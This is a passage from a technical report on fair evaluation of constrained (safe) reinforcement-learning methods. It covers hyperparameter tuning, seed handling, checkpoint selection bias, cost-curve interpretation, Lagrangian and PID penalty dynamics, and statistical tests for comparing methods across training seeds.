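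Tuning is harder to match. Every method has hyperparameters, settings the designer chooses before training, such as the size of each update. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, varied these settings for three standard algorithms. The worst value they tried performed within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases.

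Tomilin and colleagues give an example. PPO's clipping parameter limits how far an update can usefully change the probability of an action. At 0.3, raising that probability by more than 30% has no further benefit, and at 0.1 the limit is 10%. The table shows reward, then cost, on the easiest version of Point Push, where a robot pushes a block to a goal. PPO-PID is a Lagrangian method designed to reduce overshoot. Each result is an average over three training seeds after 300 million steps.

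| Method | Clipping at 0.3 (default) | Clipping at 0.2 | Clipping at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 / 24.6 | 74.7 / 25.1 | 81.2 / 24.9 |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 / 25.2 | 75.3 / 24.9 | 81.4 / 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 / 25.3 | 66.7 / 25.4 | 82.1 / 25.9 |
| FOCOPS (does not use clipping) | 50.3 / 24.2 | – | – |

At the default setting, FOCOPS is well ahead of the other three methods, but all three overtake it at 0.1, with almost no change in cost. Three seeds is a small sample, and PPO-PID's reward at the default setting was only 20.8 in a second, longer set of runs. Still, a reward gain of about 50 is much larger than that variation.

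The benchmark's main results use the default of 0.3 for every method, and FOCOPS wins this task. That default came from software tuned for robots that run without a cost limit. Using it for every method was unfair because it held back three of them and did not affect FOCOPS.

Changing one setting in FOCOPS also raised its reward, to 71.2 after 500 million steps. A team promoting FOCOPS could compare this with the 32.1 that PPO-Lagrangian earned at its defaults in the same set of runs, and report more than twice the reward. A team promoting PPO-Lagrangian could compare its tuned 81.2 with the default 50.3 for FOCOPS and report a 61% advantage. All four figures are accurate, but each team would be mixing the effect of its method with the effect of tuning. The same problem affects any result in which a new method beats an untuned baseline.

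*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends, at a minimum, trying the same number of hyperparameter settings for every algorithm, using the same number of training runs per setting, and counting any tuning done while developing the new method. Automatic search can reduce the number of runs needed. On two simple tasks, the most consistent tool that Eimer and colleagues tested used ten full training runs to roughly match or beat the best single result from 125 runs. Random search was less reliable and sometimes failed to find good settings, so one unlucky search can leave a baseline poorly tuned.

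Tuning should also use the same criterion as the comparison. On a robot-arm task, one setting of a method called PPOSauté earned a reward of 194.4 at a cost of 102.2, while the default earned 24.8 at a cost of 12.1. Someone tuning for reward alone would choose the first setting, even though its cost is four times the budget.

### Separate seeds and shared episodes

A hyperparameter setting can look good because it suited the training seeds used to choose it. Eimer and colleagues recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing, and note that papers rarely report which seeds they used for each. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) describes the same problem in programs that solve logic puzzles. As an example, it tunes one such program with 1, 10 or 100 fixed seeds, then measures the program's speed on 1,000 other seeds.

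Tuning with only a few seeds makes conclusions less stable. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments in which settings were chosen using three seeds and then evaluated using 250. The conclusions varied more between experiments than when the settings were chosen using 100 seeds.

For the car, a team could assign seeds like this:

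| Stage | Training seeds | Evaluation seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing hyperparameters | 100–104 | 1000–1049 |
| Training the controllers to compare | 0–9 | none |
| Choosing a saved controller from each run | no new training | 2000–2049 |
| Final test | no new training | 3000–3499 |

This helps only if the simulator turns the different numbers into different situations.

Every method should face the same final test episodes. Some layouts are harder than others, and sharing them prevents one method from getting an easier set. It also makes the comparison more precise. If A and B are two controllers' costs on the same layout, then

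$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

Suppose each controller's cost has a standard deviation of 30, and the correlation between their costs is 0.6 because the same layouts are difficult for both. The variance of the difference is 900 + 900 − 1,080 = 720. With separate layouts, the covariance would be zero and the variance 1,800, so the team would need 2.5 times as many episodes for the same precision. The team gets this benefit only if it analyzes the difference in cost on each layout. Using the same layouts does not reduce the variation between training seeds.

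*Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares training methods for a survival game on the same 1,024 worlds. One evaluation seed generates all the worlds, and a separate stream of random numbers controls the sampled actions and later events. With a single stream, a controller that used extra random numbers in one episode could change the starting layout of the next.

Before relying on shared episodes, the evaluator should check that the seed controls the simulator as intended. Running the same controller twice with the same evaluation seed and the same random choices of action should produce identical rollouts. Changing the evaluation seed should change the starting layout, and two controllers given the same seed should start from the same layout. Zhu and colleagues played each world ten times, and the first pass reproduced their earlier results, including the success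 rates for all 67 achievements in the game.

### Choosing a saved controller

Training software usually saves the controller at intervals, and the last one is not always the best, because an update can make a controller worse. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) compared three rules for selecting a controller. "Last" takes the final controller, "train" takes the one with the best average return over recent training episodes, and "validation" runs a few extra episodes at intervals and takes the controller with the best average return in those. The study trained PPO with 30 seeds on each of seven tasks, then estimated every controller's true return from the same 500 starting states, none of which the validation rule had used.

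The validation rule picked a better controller than each of the other two rules in about 66% of comparisons. Leaving out ties, its choice beat the last controller in 66% of cases where performance had dropped only slightly from its peak, and in every case where performance had dropped severely. The comparison somewhat favors validation, because Echevarrieta and colleagues tuned its two settings for accuracy on the same tasks, while the "last" rule has no settings to tune. The extra validation episodes also increased the resources used for training by about 20%, which a fair comparison should include.

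The study covered only return. A rule for selecting safe controllers also has to include cost, for example by choosing the controller with the highest return among those whose validation cost is within budget. Every method should use the same rule, the same number of saved controllers and the same number of validation episodes. A method with 100 saved controllers has more chances of a lucky score than one with ten.

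Luck matters a great deal when the tests are short. Suppose a run leaves 20 saved controllers, each of which fails in 10% of episodes, and the evaluator tests each one in ten independent episodes. Any one controller has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of a spotless record. The probability that at least one of the 20 has a spotless record is

$$1-\big(1-0.9^{10}\big)^{20}\approx 0.9998 .$$

On average, about seven of them will have no failures in ten episodes. An evaluator who reports only one of those seven describes its episodes correctly but gives a false impression of the controller.

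The remedy is to test the chosen controller on new episodes and use only those to estimate its failure rate. In 100 new episodes, this controller would fail about ten times on average, and its chance of again having no failures would be less than 1 in 30,000. The same remedy applies if the 20 controllers behave alike and face the same ten layouts. Their results are then not independent, so the probability that at least one controller has no failures is lower, falling to 35% if they always fail on the same layouts.

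Average costs have the same problem. Suppose all 20 controllers have a true average cost of 30, over the budget of 25, with a standard deviation of 30 across episodes. With ten episodes each, the lowest of the 20 measured averages will typically be around 12, so the evaluator would choose that controller and judge it comfortably safe. Picking the best training run out of ten, or the best rollouts to show as videos, creates a similar bias.

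Always testing the final controller avoids this bias, because the test results play no part in the choice. However, the final controller may be worse than an earlier one from the same run. Either rule is acceptable if the evaluator fixes it in advance. Testing the final controller measures how good the controller is when training stops, while testing a selected one measures how good a controller the team can find by training and then selecting.

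### Sampled or fixed actions

A controller can stay within its budget when it samples its actions during a test but exceed it when it always takes the most likely action. Suppose the car chooses between a short route with a cost of 40 and a longer route with no cost, and takes the short one 60% of the time. With sampled actions, its average cost is 24, just within the budget. If it always takes the more likely route, its cost is 40 in every episode.

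The error can also go the other way. A car that steers just clear of a hazard may have no cost when it always takes the central action, but sampling adds small random movements that sometimes push it into the hazard. Lagrangian training usually adjusts its penalty using sampled actions, so a test that always takes the central action can give a very different cost from the one that training controlled.

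The test should use the mode in which the controller will operate, and every method in a comparison should follow the same rule. If that mode is undecided, the evaluator can report results for both. It also matters whether the scores come from test episodes or training rollouts. Tomilin and colleagues describe their scores as averages over 128 test episodes in the main text, but as coming from training rollouts in an appendix. They also do not say whether the test actions were sampled, so it is unclear how much of the reported cost came from exploration.

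When a controller samples its actions, its results can vary between attempts from the same starting situation, which is a reason to repeat each situation. Zhu and colleagues sampled actions in all ten attempts at each of their 1,024 worlds. Against one type of enemy, each of their three main controllers won some attempts but not others in 756 to 800 of those worlds. A single attempt at each world would not have shown this variation.

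### Test episodes and crashed runs

The evaluator should fix the number of final test episodes in advance and use the same number for every controller. Checking the results after every batch and stopping when the preferred method is ahead produces false advantages more often than the reported statistics suggest. If the planned test turns out to be too small, the safest option is to run a new test of a fixed size and report the results of both.

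Finally, the evaluator should keep a record of every training run, including those that crashed or that someone stopped. Suppose a method's training breaks down in three of ten runs and produces excellent controllers in the other seven. Reporting only those seven would hide the 30% failure rate. If a power cut stops a run, the team can repeat it with the same seed, because the failure has nothing to do with the method. The evaluator should decide how to tell these cases apart before seeing the results, since people may be tempted to blame the computer when a method they favor fails.

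When Zhu and colleagues compared their new method with a baseline, an automatic check ended three baseline runs early, after 13,600 to 15,000 of the planned 15,300 updates. They trained three new baseline runs to the end with the check turned off and reported both groups. The stopped runs scored 41.4 on average and the completed runs 41.9, so early stopping could explain little of the new method's lead of almost five points. They also reported that one run of their own method had stopped and resumed near the end, with some of its random-number generators reset.

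## Reading curves of reward and cost

Training curves are often the first results an evaluator looks at and the main record of what happened while the controller was learning. One line can summarize thousands of episodes, so its shape depends partly on how the software selected, averaged and smoothed them.

### How a point gets onto the plot

Each point on a curve is usually an average over a batch of episodes. With OmniSafe's settings for runs of 10 million steps, each batch contains 20,000 steps, or 20 full episodes of the car task. With its settings for runs of one million steps, each batch contains only 2,048 steps, or about two episodes. If the cost of a single episode has a standard deviation of 30, the standard error of the average is about 6.7 for 20 episodes and about 21 for two. A curve with two episodes per point will therefore look much rougher, even if the controllers are equally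 steady.

A curve can plot episodes from training, when the controller is still exploring, or from separate tests between updates. The tests show how well the controller performed at each stage, but only the training episodes show what the system did while it was learning. Ray and colleagues recommend counting all of that training experience when the claim is about safety during training.

Plotting software often smooths the curve too, by replacing each point with the average of a window of neighboring points. Suppose the cost is 20 at every point except one, where it jumps to 120. A window of 10 points lowers the spike to 30, just over the budget of 25. A window of 50 lowers it to 22, which hides the violation. Smoothing over past points also makes changes appear late. If the cost drops from 75 to 20, the average over a 20-point window stays above 25 for another 18 points. The caption should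 state the window size, and a faint line behind the smoothed one can show the original values.

### What the shaded band means

Most papers plot the average of several training runs and shade a band around it. Suppose five runs end with costs of 5, 15, 20, 30 and 50, which average 24. The table shows three bands an author might draw, and how each would change for 20 runs with the same mean and standard deviation.

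| Band | What it describes | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ± standard deviation | how much runs differ | 6.9 to 41.1 | 6.9 to 41.1 |
| Mean ± standard error | typical error in the mean | 16.4 to 31.6 | 20.2 to 27.8 |
| 95% confidence interval | uncertainty about the method's true mean | 2.8 to 45.2 | 16.0 to 32.0 |

The confidence intervals use Student's t-distribution, which allows for the small number of runs. With five runs, the standard-error band is less than half as wide as either of the others, and three of the five runs lie outside it. A method will look more consistent in a paper that plots the standard error than in one that plots the standard deviation of the same data.

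Captions do not always make clear which kind of band is plotted. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) label the shading around their five-seed curves "variance" in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. Variance is in squared units (292.5 for the five costs above), so a band of that width would make little sense. They probably plotted the standard deviation.

A ± figure in a table can be just as unclear. OmniSafe's results list P3O's cost on PointGoal2 as 65.8 ± 195.8. The standard deviation of n non-negative numbers is at most √n times their mean, or 2.24 times for five numbers. Here the ratio is about 3, so the ± figure must come from at least nine measurements. It cannot be the spread between the averages of five training runs, and probably includes differences between single episodes.

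### Averages that match no run

Suppose the cost budget is 25, and one run has a cost of 50 while another has a cost of 0. Their average is 25, so a plot of the mean shows the method meeting its budget even though one run has twice the allowed cost.

Averaging can also hide swings over time. Suppose the costs of two runs both swing between 5 and 45, but one is high whenever the other is low. Their average is a flat line at 25. The standard-deviation band would be wide, but it would look the same for two steady runs, one at 5 and one at 45. Both of the swinging controllers go over budget about half the time, while only one of the steady controllers ever does.

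The simplest remedy is to draw a thin line for each run, with the average on top if it helps. Even with only three runs, the separate lines show more than the average alone. With ten or more, each method can have its own panel. A second plot underneath can show the share of runs over budget at each point, which would be 50% throughout both examples.

### Why cost swings under a Lagrangian method

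The penalty weight in a Lagrangian method reflects the running total of past excesses over the budget. Engineers call this integral control. It tends to overshoot, because the weight keeps rising until the cost is back within budget, and by then the weight is too high.

A small invented example shows the cycle. Suppose pursuing reward adds 10 to the car's cost at each update, while each unit of penalty weight subtracts 10. A weight of 1 would hold the cost steady. Training starts with a cost of 25 and a weight of 0, and after each update the method adds 0.02 times the cost's excess over 25 to the weight. The last two columns include a correction explained below.

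| Update | Cost, integral only | Weight | Cost, with proportional term | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0.00 | 25.0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 0.56 | 38.0 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 47.3 | 1.45 | 34.0 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 34.7 | 2.00 | 27.9 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 14.7 | 1.79 | 24.8 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.98 | 24.1 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 0.18 | 24.4 | 0.98 |

With the integral alone, the cost peaks at about 47 around updates 3 and 4. The weight peaks at update 6, at twice the value needed, and pushes the cost down almost to zero. The weight then falls too far, and the cycle repeats about every 14 updates. If training stopped at update 4, the final controller would have a cost of 47, but if it stopped at update 10, the cost would be 2.5.

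The weight peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the cost. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, show the same lag in the training of a simulated four-legged robot that presses buttons. They explain it with an older analysis of constrained optimization. In one dimension, let x be a setting of the controller, f(x) the negative of its reward and g(x) its cost minus the budget. With a dot for the rate of change during training, a prime for the slope with respect to x and α for the step size of the weight, the updates are

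$$\dot x=-f'(x)-\lambda g'(x),\qquad \dot\lambda=\alpha\,g(x).$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot x+A\,\dot x+\alpha\,g(x)\,g'(x)=0,\qquad A=f''(x)+\lambda g''(x).$$

This equation has the same form as the one for a mass on a spring. The last term pulls the controller back toward the budget, and A acts as friction. If A is small, the controller swings past the budget and back many times before it settles.

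### Damping the swings

Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the weight. Writing e for the latest cost minus the budget, the rule is

$$\lambda_t=\max\!\Big(0,\;K_P\,e_t+K_I\sum_{i\le t}e_i+K_D\,(e_t-e_{t-1})\Big).$$

The sum is the integral term of the ordinary method. The proportional term, with strength K_P, responds to the current excess, so the weight rises as soon as the cost does and falls as the cost falls. In the spring equation, the proportional term changes the friction from A to A + β(g′)², where β is the strength of the new term. Since β(g′)² cannot be negative, it can only help to damp the swings. In the invented example, a proportional strength of 0.05 reduces the peak cost from 47 to 38, and the cost then settles close to 25.

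The derivative term, with strength K_D, responds to how fast the cost is changing. It can raise the penalty weight while the cost is climbing but still within budget. It also responds to noise. If each measured cost has a standard error of 6.7, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 9.5, so the penalty weight may jump when the controller has barely changed. Tomilin and colleagues smooth this term heavily in their version.

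Training results support the damping effect, but a steadier cost is not always lower. In OmniSafe's car results, PPO-PID, which uses this rule, had a cost of 30.7 ± 7.5, compared with 21.7 ± 32.1 for PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-PID's spread was much smaller, but its average was over the budget of 25.

*CSPO* (2026), a paper on another constrained method, points out that the new terms also add settings to tune. Tomilin and colleagues found that lowering the proportional strength from 10 to 1 raised PPO-PID's cost on Point Goal from 25.1 to 28.3. On Point Push, the same change nearly doubled the reward and slightly lowered the cost. These are averages of three runs, but they suggest that one setting will not suit every task.

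A very unsafe start causes a different problem. One update with an average episode cost of 225 adds 200 to the running sum of excesses, but even a cost of zero subtracts only 25 per update, so recovery takes at least eight updates. The plot shows a spike followed by a long stretch of low cost and low reward. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) describes a worse case, in which the controller must be safe with a probability of 99.9%. Even perfect safety exceeds this target by only 0.001, so the sum shrinks extremely slowly. While the violation is large, the paper's method stops adding to the sum and relies on the proportional term.

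Newer methods try to anticipate the swings. Zhang and colleagues use recent costs to estimate how much the cost is drifting for reasons other than the penalty, then adjust the weight to cancel that drift. Their method also replaces the fixed budget with a target that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the budget. On a task in which a car pushes a box, TRPO exceeded its budget during 55% of training with the ordinary Lagrangian update, 45% with the PID rule and 29% with the new method. On a racing-car task with DDPG, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, the figures were 71%, 72% and 68%, so neither the PID rule nor the new method helped much.

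Zhang and colleagues' tests show that their method's settings still matter, although they say it avoids trial-and-error tuning. When they varied one of its strength settings from 0.01 to 1, the share of training spent over budget ranged from 20% to 70%. Even the highest share was below the PID rule's 79% in the same test.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recompute the penalty weight from each batch instead of adjusting the previous one. Using the exact solution for a fixed controller would make the swings worse, because it sets no penalty when the cost is under budget and the largest allowed penalty when it is over. Their formula makes the change gradual. It also starts the penalty early, when the mean cost plus a second average that favors high-reward episodes exceeds the budget. If the two averages are about equal and the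 budget is 25, the penalty starts at a mean cost of about 12.5. The method has no step size for the weight, but it has other settings to choose. Its convergence proof covers controllers stored as tables, not neural networks.

### Cost over the whole of training

To compare how methods behave during training, the evaluator needs to reduce each curve to a number. One option is Ray and colleagues' cost rate, the average cost per training step. Multiplying the rate by the average episode length gives the cost of an average training episode, which the evaluator can compare with the budget. Ray and colleagues prefer the rate to the total cost because it allows comparisons between runs of somewhat different lengths. They count all cost, not only the cost above the budget, because a step can be unsafe even when the episode stays within budget.

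In their CRAX benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues count only the excess. If C(t) is the episode cost after t training steps, and training runs from T₀ to T₁, then

$$\text{cumulative violation}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt .$$

Suppose the budget is 25 per episode, and the car's episode cost is 75 for the first fifth of training and 20 afterwards. The excess is 50 for the first fifth and zero for the rest, so the cumulative violation is 0.2 × 50 / 25 = 0.4. This means the excess averages 40% of the budget over training. The average episode cost is 31, which gives a cost rate of 0.031 with episodes of 1,000 steps.

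Other curves can have the same cost rate:

| Cost during training | Cost rate | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|
| 31 throughout | 0.031 | 0.24 |
| 75 for the first fifth, then 20 | 0.031 | 0.40 |
| 62 for half the time, 0 for the other half | 0.031 | 0.74 |

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate cannot distinguish a steady cost from one that fluctuates widely. Cumulative violation can, but it is zero both for a car that is never in a hazard and for one that spends 25 steps per episode in hazards. Both measures are therefore worth reporting.

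Training for longer is also enough to improve both numbers. If the car trained for twice as long, with a cost of 20 throughout the extra time, its cumulative violation would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, even though all the early violations would still have happened. To support a claim about harm during training, the table should also include the total number of unsafe steps.

The evaluator should calculate cumulative violation for each run and then average the results. If one run stays at a cost of 50 and another at 0, their violation scores are 1 and 0, which average to 0.5. Averaging the two cost curves first gives a flat line at 25 and a violation score of 0.

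Tomilin and colleagues measure the speed of learning in a similar way. Reward efficiency is the area under the reward curve, divided by the length of training and by the best final reward R* of any constrained method in the comparison:

$$\text{reward efficiency}=\frac{1}{R^{*}(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}R(t)\,dt .$$

Reward efficiency combines the speed of learning with the level reached. If R* is 40, a method that has a reward of 20 throughout training scores 0.5. A method that has a reward of 10 in the first half and 30 in the second also scores 0.5, but it produces a better final controller, so reward efficiency cannot replace the final reward.

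### Similar endings, different training

On the easiest level of Humanoid Velocity, where a humanoid robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID finished with similar rewards (2,443 and 2,416) and costs (12.0 and 14.3) in the CRAX tests. Both had exceeded the cost budget of 25 during training, but PPO-PID had a lower cumulative violation, as it did on every task where either method exceeded the budget.

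P3O learned faster than both PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID on five of the eight tasks. Its average reward efficiency was 0.59, against 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPO-PID. It also had the largest violations on every task where violations occurred, except Point Circle. On Humanoid Velocity its cumulative violation was above 1, meaning that its average excess over the budget during training was larger than the budget itself. Its final cost of 19.3 was within budget, so a table of final results would not show this.

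Despite its extra violations, P3O did not produce a better controller on that task, where its final reward was only 1,626. A method can also avoid violations without learning the task well. FOCOPS was the only one of the four methods compared that never exceeded the cost budget on Humanoid Velocity, but its final reward was 228 and its controller had barely learned to run.

### Outliers, bonuses and axes

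OmniSafe's *Case Study* compares methods partly by their "extremes", the highest violations during training. According to the captions, the plots cover five random seeds and omit data points more than three standard deviations away, which removes some of the values being compared. *Case Study* concludes that PPO-Lagrangian produces larger extremes than PPO-PID. This may well be true, but the plots cannot show how large the worst extremes were.

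Suppose a filter removes costs more than three standard deviations above the mean, and that 98 of 100 episodes have a cost of 20 while two have a cost of 300. The mean is 25.6 and the standard deviation is 39.2, so the filter removes everything above about 143. Without the two bad episodes, the mean falls to 20 and the method appears to be within budget. If 20 episodes had a cost of 300, the cutoff would be 412 and the filter would keep them all. With only two possible costs, this filter removes the high-cost episodes when they make up less than a tenth of the total, so it hides harm when it is rare. An evaluator should remove a cost only after finding a recording error, and should report the removal. If a few huge values make the plot hard to read, they can go in a separate panel.

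A reward curve can rise even when the robot isn't completing its task. Many tasks add a shaping bonus, a small reward for partial progress that makes learning easier. In Point Push, the robot earns some reward just for approaching the block, so the curve can rise before the block has moved. On Humanoid Height, the robot receives 1 point per step in addition to its forward speed, less a small penalty for effort. A robot that stands still for a full episode of 1,000 steps could therefore earn nearly 1,000 points, so PPO-PID's reward of 1,087 on the middle level may represent very little walking. A plot of goals reached or distance covered would show how much of the task the robot completed.

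A method's own penalties can also end up in the reward curve. PPOSauté replaces the reward with a penalty once the controller has used up its budget. When Tomilin and colleagues increased this penalty, PPOSauté's recorded reward on Reacher Reach, a robot-arm task, fell to −135. The task's reward formula has no negative terms, so the figure apparently includes the penalty. Rewards for different methods are comparable only if the software records the task's reward before the method changes it.

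The scale of the axis also affects how safe a method looks. Unconstrained PPO had a cost of 1,153 on Humanoid Velocity. If it shares a plot 10 centimeters high with the constrained methods, on an axis from 0 to 1,200, the budget line is about 2 millimeters above the bottom and a cost of twice the budget is about 4 millimeters above it, so the constrained methods all look safe. A very narrow axis makes a difference of one unit look dramatic. Plotting the unconstrained method separately keeps it from compressing the other curves, and giving the highest cost in the caption reveals any spikes beyond the top of the axis.

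### When cost during training matters

If a controller is trained entirely in a simulator and stops learning before anyone uses it, violations during training hurt nobody. A method that crashes a simulated car thousands of times is acceptable if its final controller is safe, and the evidence for that comes from tests of the final controller, including its worst episodes. The cost curve still helps to spot a method whose cost was fluctuating when training stopped.

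If a physical car trained for 10 million steps with the costs in the worked example, it would spend 310,000 steps in real hazards, nearly half of them in the first fifth of training. Teams that train in a simulator before continuing on the real machine should start a new curve at the first physical step, because a low average over both stages could hide a dangerous start on the hardware.

A controller that keeps learning in use may commit new safety violations each time its conditions change. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that has to adapt as the terrain changes and its parts wear out. In one of the paper's simulated tests, a running robot loses a leg or gets it back every million steps, which can cause new violations while the controller adapts. A cost rate for the whole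 run would average these periods with the ones between them that have fewer violations, so the evaluator should calculate it separately for the period after each change.

Coursey and colleagues call violations during adaptation unacceptable for physical systems, but their formulation limits only the expected cost. For a rover that could tip over, the evaluator needs both a curve of average cost and a list of every failure and when it happened, at every stage of learning, because the first failure may end the mission.

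## Comparing methods across training seeds

Two groups of training runs can look as if they came from different methods even when every run used the same one. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO ten times to control the simulated robot HalfCheetah, changing only the training seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted the average of each. The curves were far enough apart to look like two algorithms, and t-tests averaged over all of training gave a p-value of 0.0016. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equal. Researchers usually call a difference significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

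There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so one example shows that a misleading split can happen but not how often. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) estimated the frequency in *How Many Random Seeds?*. They first compared five HalfCheetah runs from each of two supposedly different algorithms, which were actually the same implementation of DDPG, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). Next they took 42 runs of one algorithm and repeatedly drew two random groups from them. With five runs per group, Welch's test found a difference slightly more than 5% of the time and the bootstrap about 10% of the time (both methods are explained below). Five was a high number at the time, since according to Colas and colleagues, every paper that Henderson's group reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

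### How quickly uncertainty falls

Suppose R training runs of a method have an average result x̄ and a standard deviation s. The 95% confidence interval for the method's true mean is

$$\bar x \pm t_{R-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt R}.$$

The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and is larger for small samples, because a few runs give a poor estimate of how much runs vary. The half-width is the distance from the average to either end of the interval.

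| Training runs | Multiplier | Half-width, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 0.5 |

The first few extra runs narrow the interval most. After about ten runs the multiplier barely changes, so halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many runs.

Tomilin and colleagues measured this on their CRAX benchmark by training eight methods with 20 seeds on each of the eight tasks at the easiest level, 1,280 runs in all. The half-width, averaged over tasks, methods, reward and cost, was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but still about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway.

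A half-width of 22% may be narrow enough for comparing rewards but too wide for a safety claim. At an average cost of 25, the interval runs from 19.5 to 30.5, so the evaluator can't tell whether the method meets a budget of 25.

Three seeds can also make results look more precise than they are. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower at three seeds than at 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. With bell-shaped results and t-intervals, this would happen only about 3% of the time for any one result, and each of these figures averages 16 results. More likely, the results are lopsided, with most runs similar and an occasional run far from the rest. Tomilin and colleagues saw such runs on their hardest tasks, where training usually worked but sometimes failed to produce a useful controller.

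### Testing a difference

In the earlier example of shaded bands, five runs ended with costs of 5, 15, 20, 30 and 50. Suppose a second method's runs end with costs of 25, 35, 40, 50 and 70. The average costs are 24 and 44, so the second method's average is nearly twice the first's. Whether this difference is statistically significant depends on the test.

Welch's test divides the difference between the averages by its standard error:

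$$t=\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/R_1+s_2^2/R_2}} .$$

The test then compares the result with a t-distribution whose shape depends on both sample sizes and both spreads. It does not assume that the two methods vary equally, which matters here because PPO-Lagrangian's costs were almost six times as spread out as TRPO-Lagrangian's in OmniSafe's car results. For the ten costs above, the standard error is 10.8 and the absolute value of t is 1.85, which gives a p-value of 0.10. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −5 to 45, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a very large one.

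The bootstrap uses the observed runs as a stand-in for all the runs the method could produce. The evaluator draws five results at random from each group, allowing repeats, and records the difference between the two averages. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of those differences forms the interval. Here it runs from about 1 to 39, which excludes zero, so someone using the bootstrap would report a significant difference. But the interval is too narrow, because five runs seldom show the full range of a method's results.

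A permutation test measures how often a difference this large would occur if the method labels were arbitrary. There are 252 ways to assign five of the ten costs to the first method, and 30 of them give a difference of at least 20 in either direction, so the p-value is 30/252, or 0.12. The test needs few assumptions, but it is coarse when there are few runs. With three runs per method there are only 20 assignments, so the p-value cannot be below 0.05 for a one-sided test or 0.10 for a two-sided one.

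An evaluator who tries all three tests and reports only the bootstrap has found a difference by choosing the test. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared six tests on thousands of simulated experiments and recommended Welch's. They advised against the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs per method and against permutation tests with fewer than ten. The warning about permutation tests may be too broad. With two or three runs, their permutation test found false differences far too often, probably because of how the software handled ties. An exact test that counts every tie as evidence against a difference cannot exceed its stated error rate when the two methods have identical distributions of results.

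Welch's test can also produce too many false positives when one method's results are strongly skewed. In some of the simulations, its false positive rate was about 10% instead of 5%, even with many runs. Costs in safety experiments are often skewed this way, since most runs may be safe and a few terrible. Colas and colleagues suggest requiring a p-value below 0.01 in doubtful cases. They also found that rank tests, which textbooks often recommend for skewed data, could do worse. When one method's results were skewed and the other's were symmetric, the false positive rate of these tests increased with the number of runs.

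### Planning the number of runs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. If δ is the true difference divided by the standard deviation between runs, a two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when each method has about

$$R\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{\delta^2}$$

runs. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% error rate and the 80% power. Allowing for the unknown standard deviation adds about one run, or two for large differences.

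| True difference, in standard deviations | Runs per method for 80% power | Power with 5 runs | Power with 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 11% | 18% |
| 1 | 17 | 29% | 56% |
| 2 | 6 | 79% | 99% |

If the true average costs of a method's controllers have a standard deviation of 10, the team would need 17 runs of each method to distinguish one that averages 20 from one that averages 30. With five runs of each, the team would miss the difference about 71% of the time.

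When a small experiment finds a significant difference between methods, the measured difference also tends to be too large. With five runs per method, Welch's test finds a difference only when the averages are at least 1.5 observed standard deviations apart. If the true difference is one standard deviation, experiments that detect it will usually overestimate the benefit.

These figures assume that the team knows each controller's average cost exactly. With the numbers used earlier in this report, including a standard deviation of 30 across a controller's episodes, testing each controller on 100 episodes raises the number of runs required from 17 to about 18, and testing each on only ten raises it to 31. When training takes much more compute than simulated test episodes, running too few test episodes increases the total compute needed.

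The team also needs an estimate of the standard deviation, and a small pilot study can badly understate it. Colas and colleagues give the example of a one-sided test for a difference of 0.9 standard deviations, which requires 17 runs per method. If a five-run pilot underestimated the standard deviation by 40%, which is unlucky but not rare, the same calculation would give only seven. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs and then adding some runs to the calculated number. Few teams with a slow simulator could complete that many. The team can take a starting estimate from published results for the same task and check how the plan would change if the true standard deviation were 50% larger.

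The difference used in the calculation should be the smallest one that would matter to a user. The difference measured in the pilot may be large by chance, so the plan should not depend on it.

### Paired seeds and many comparisons

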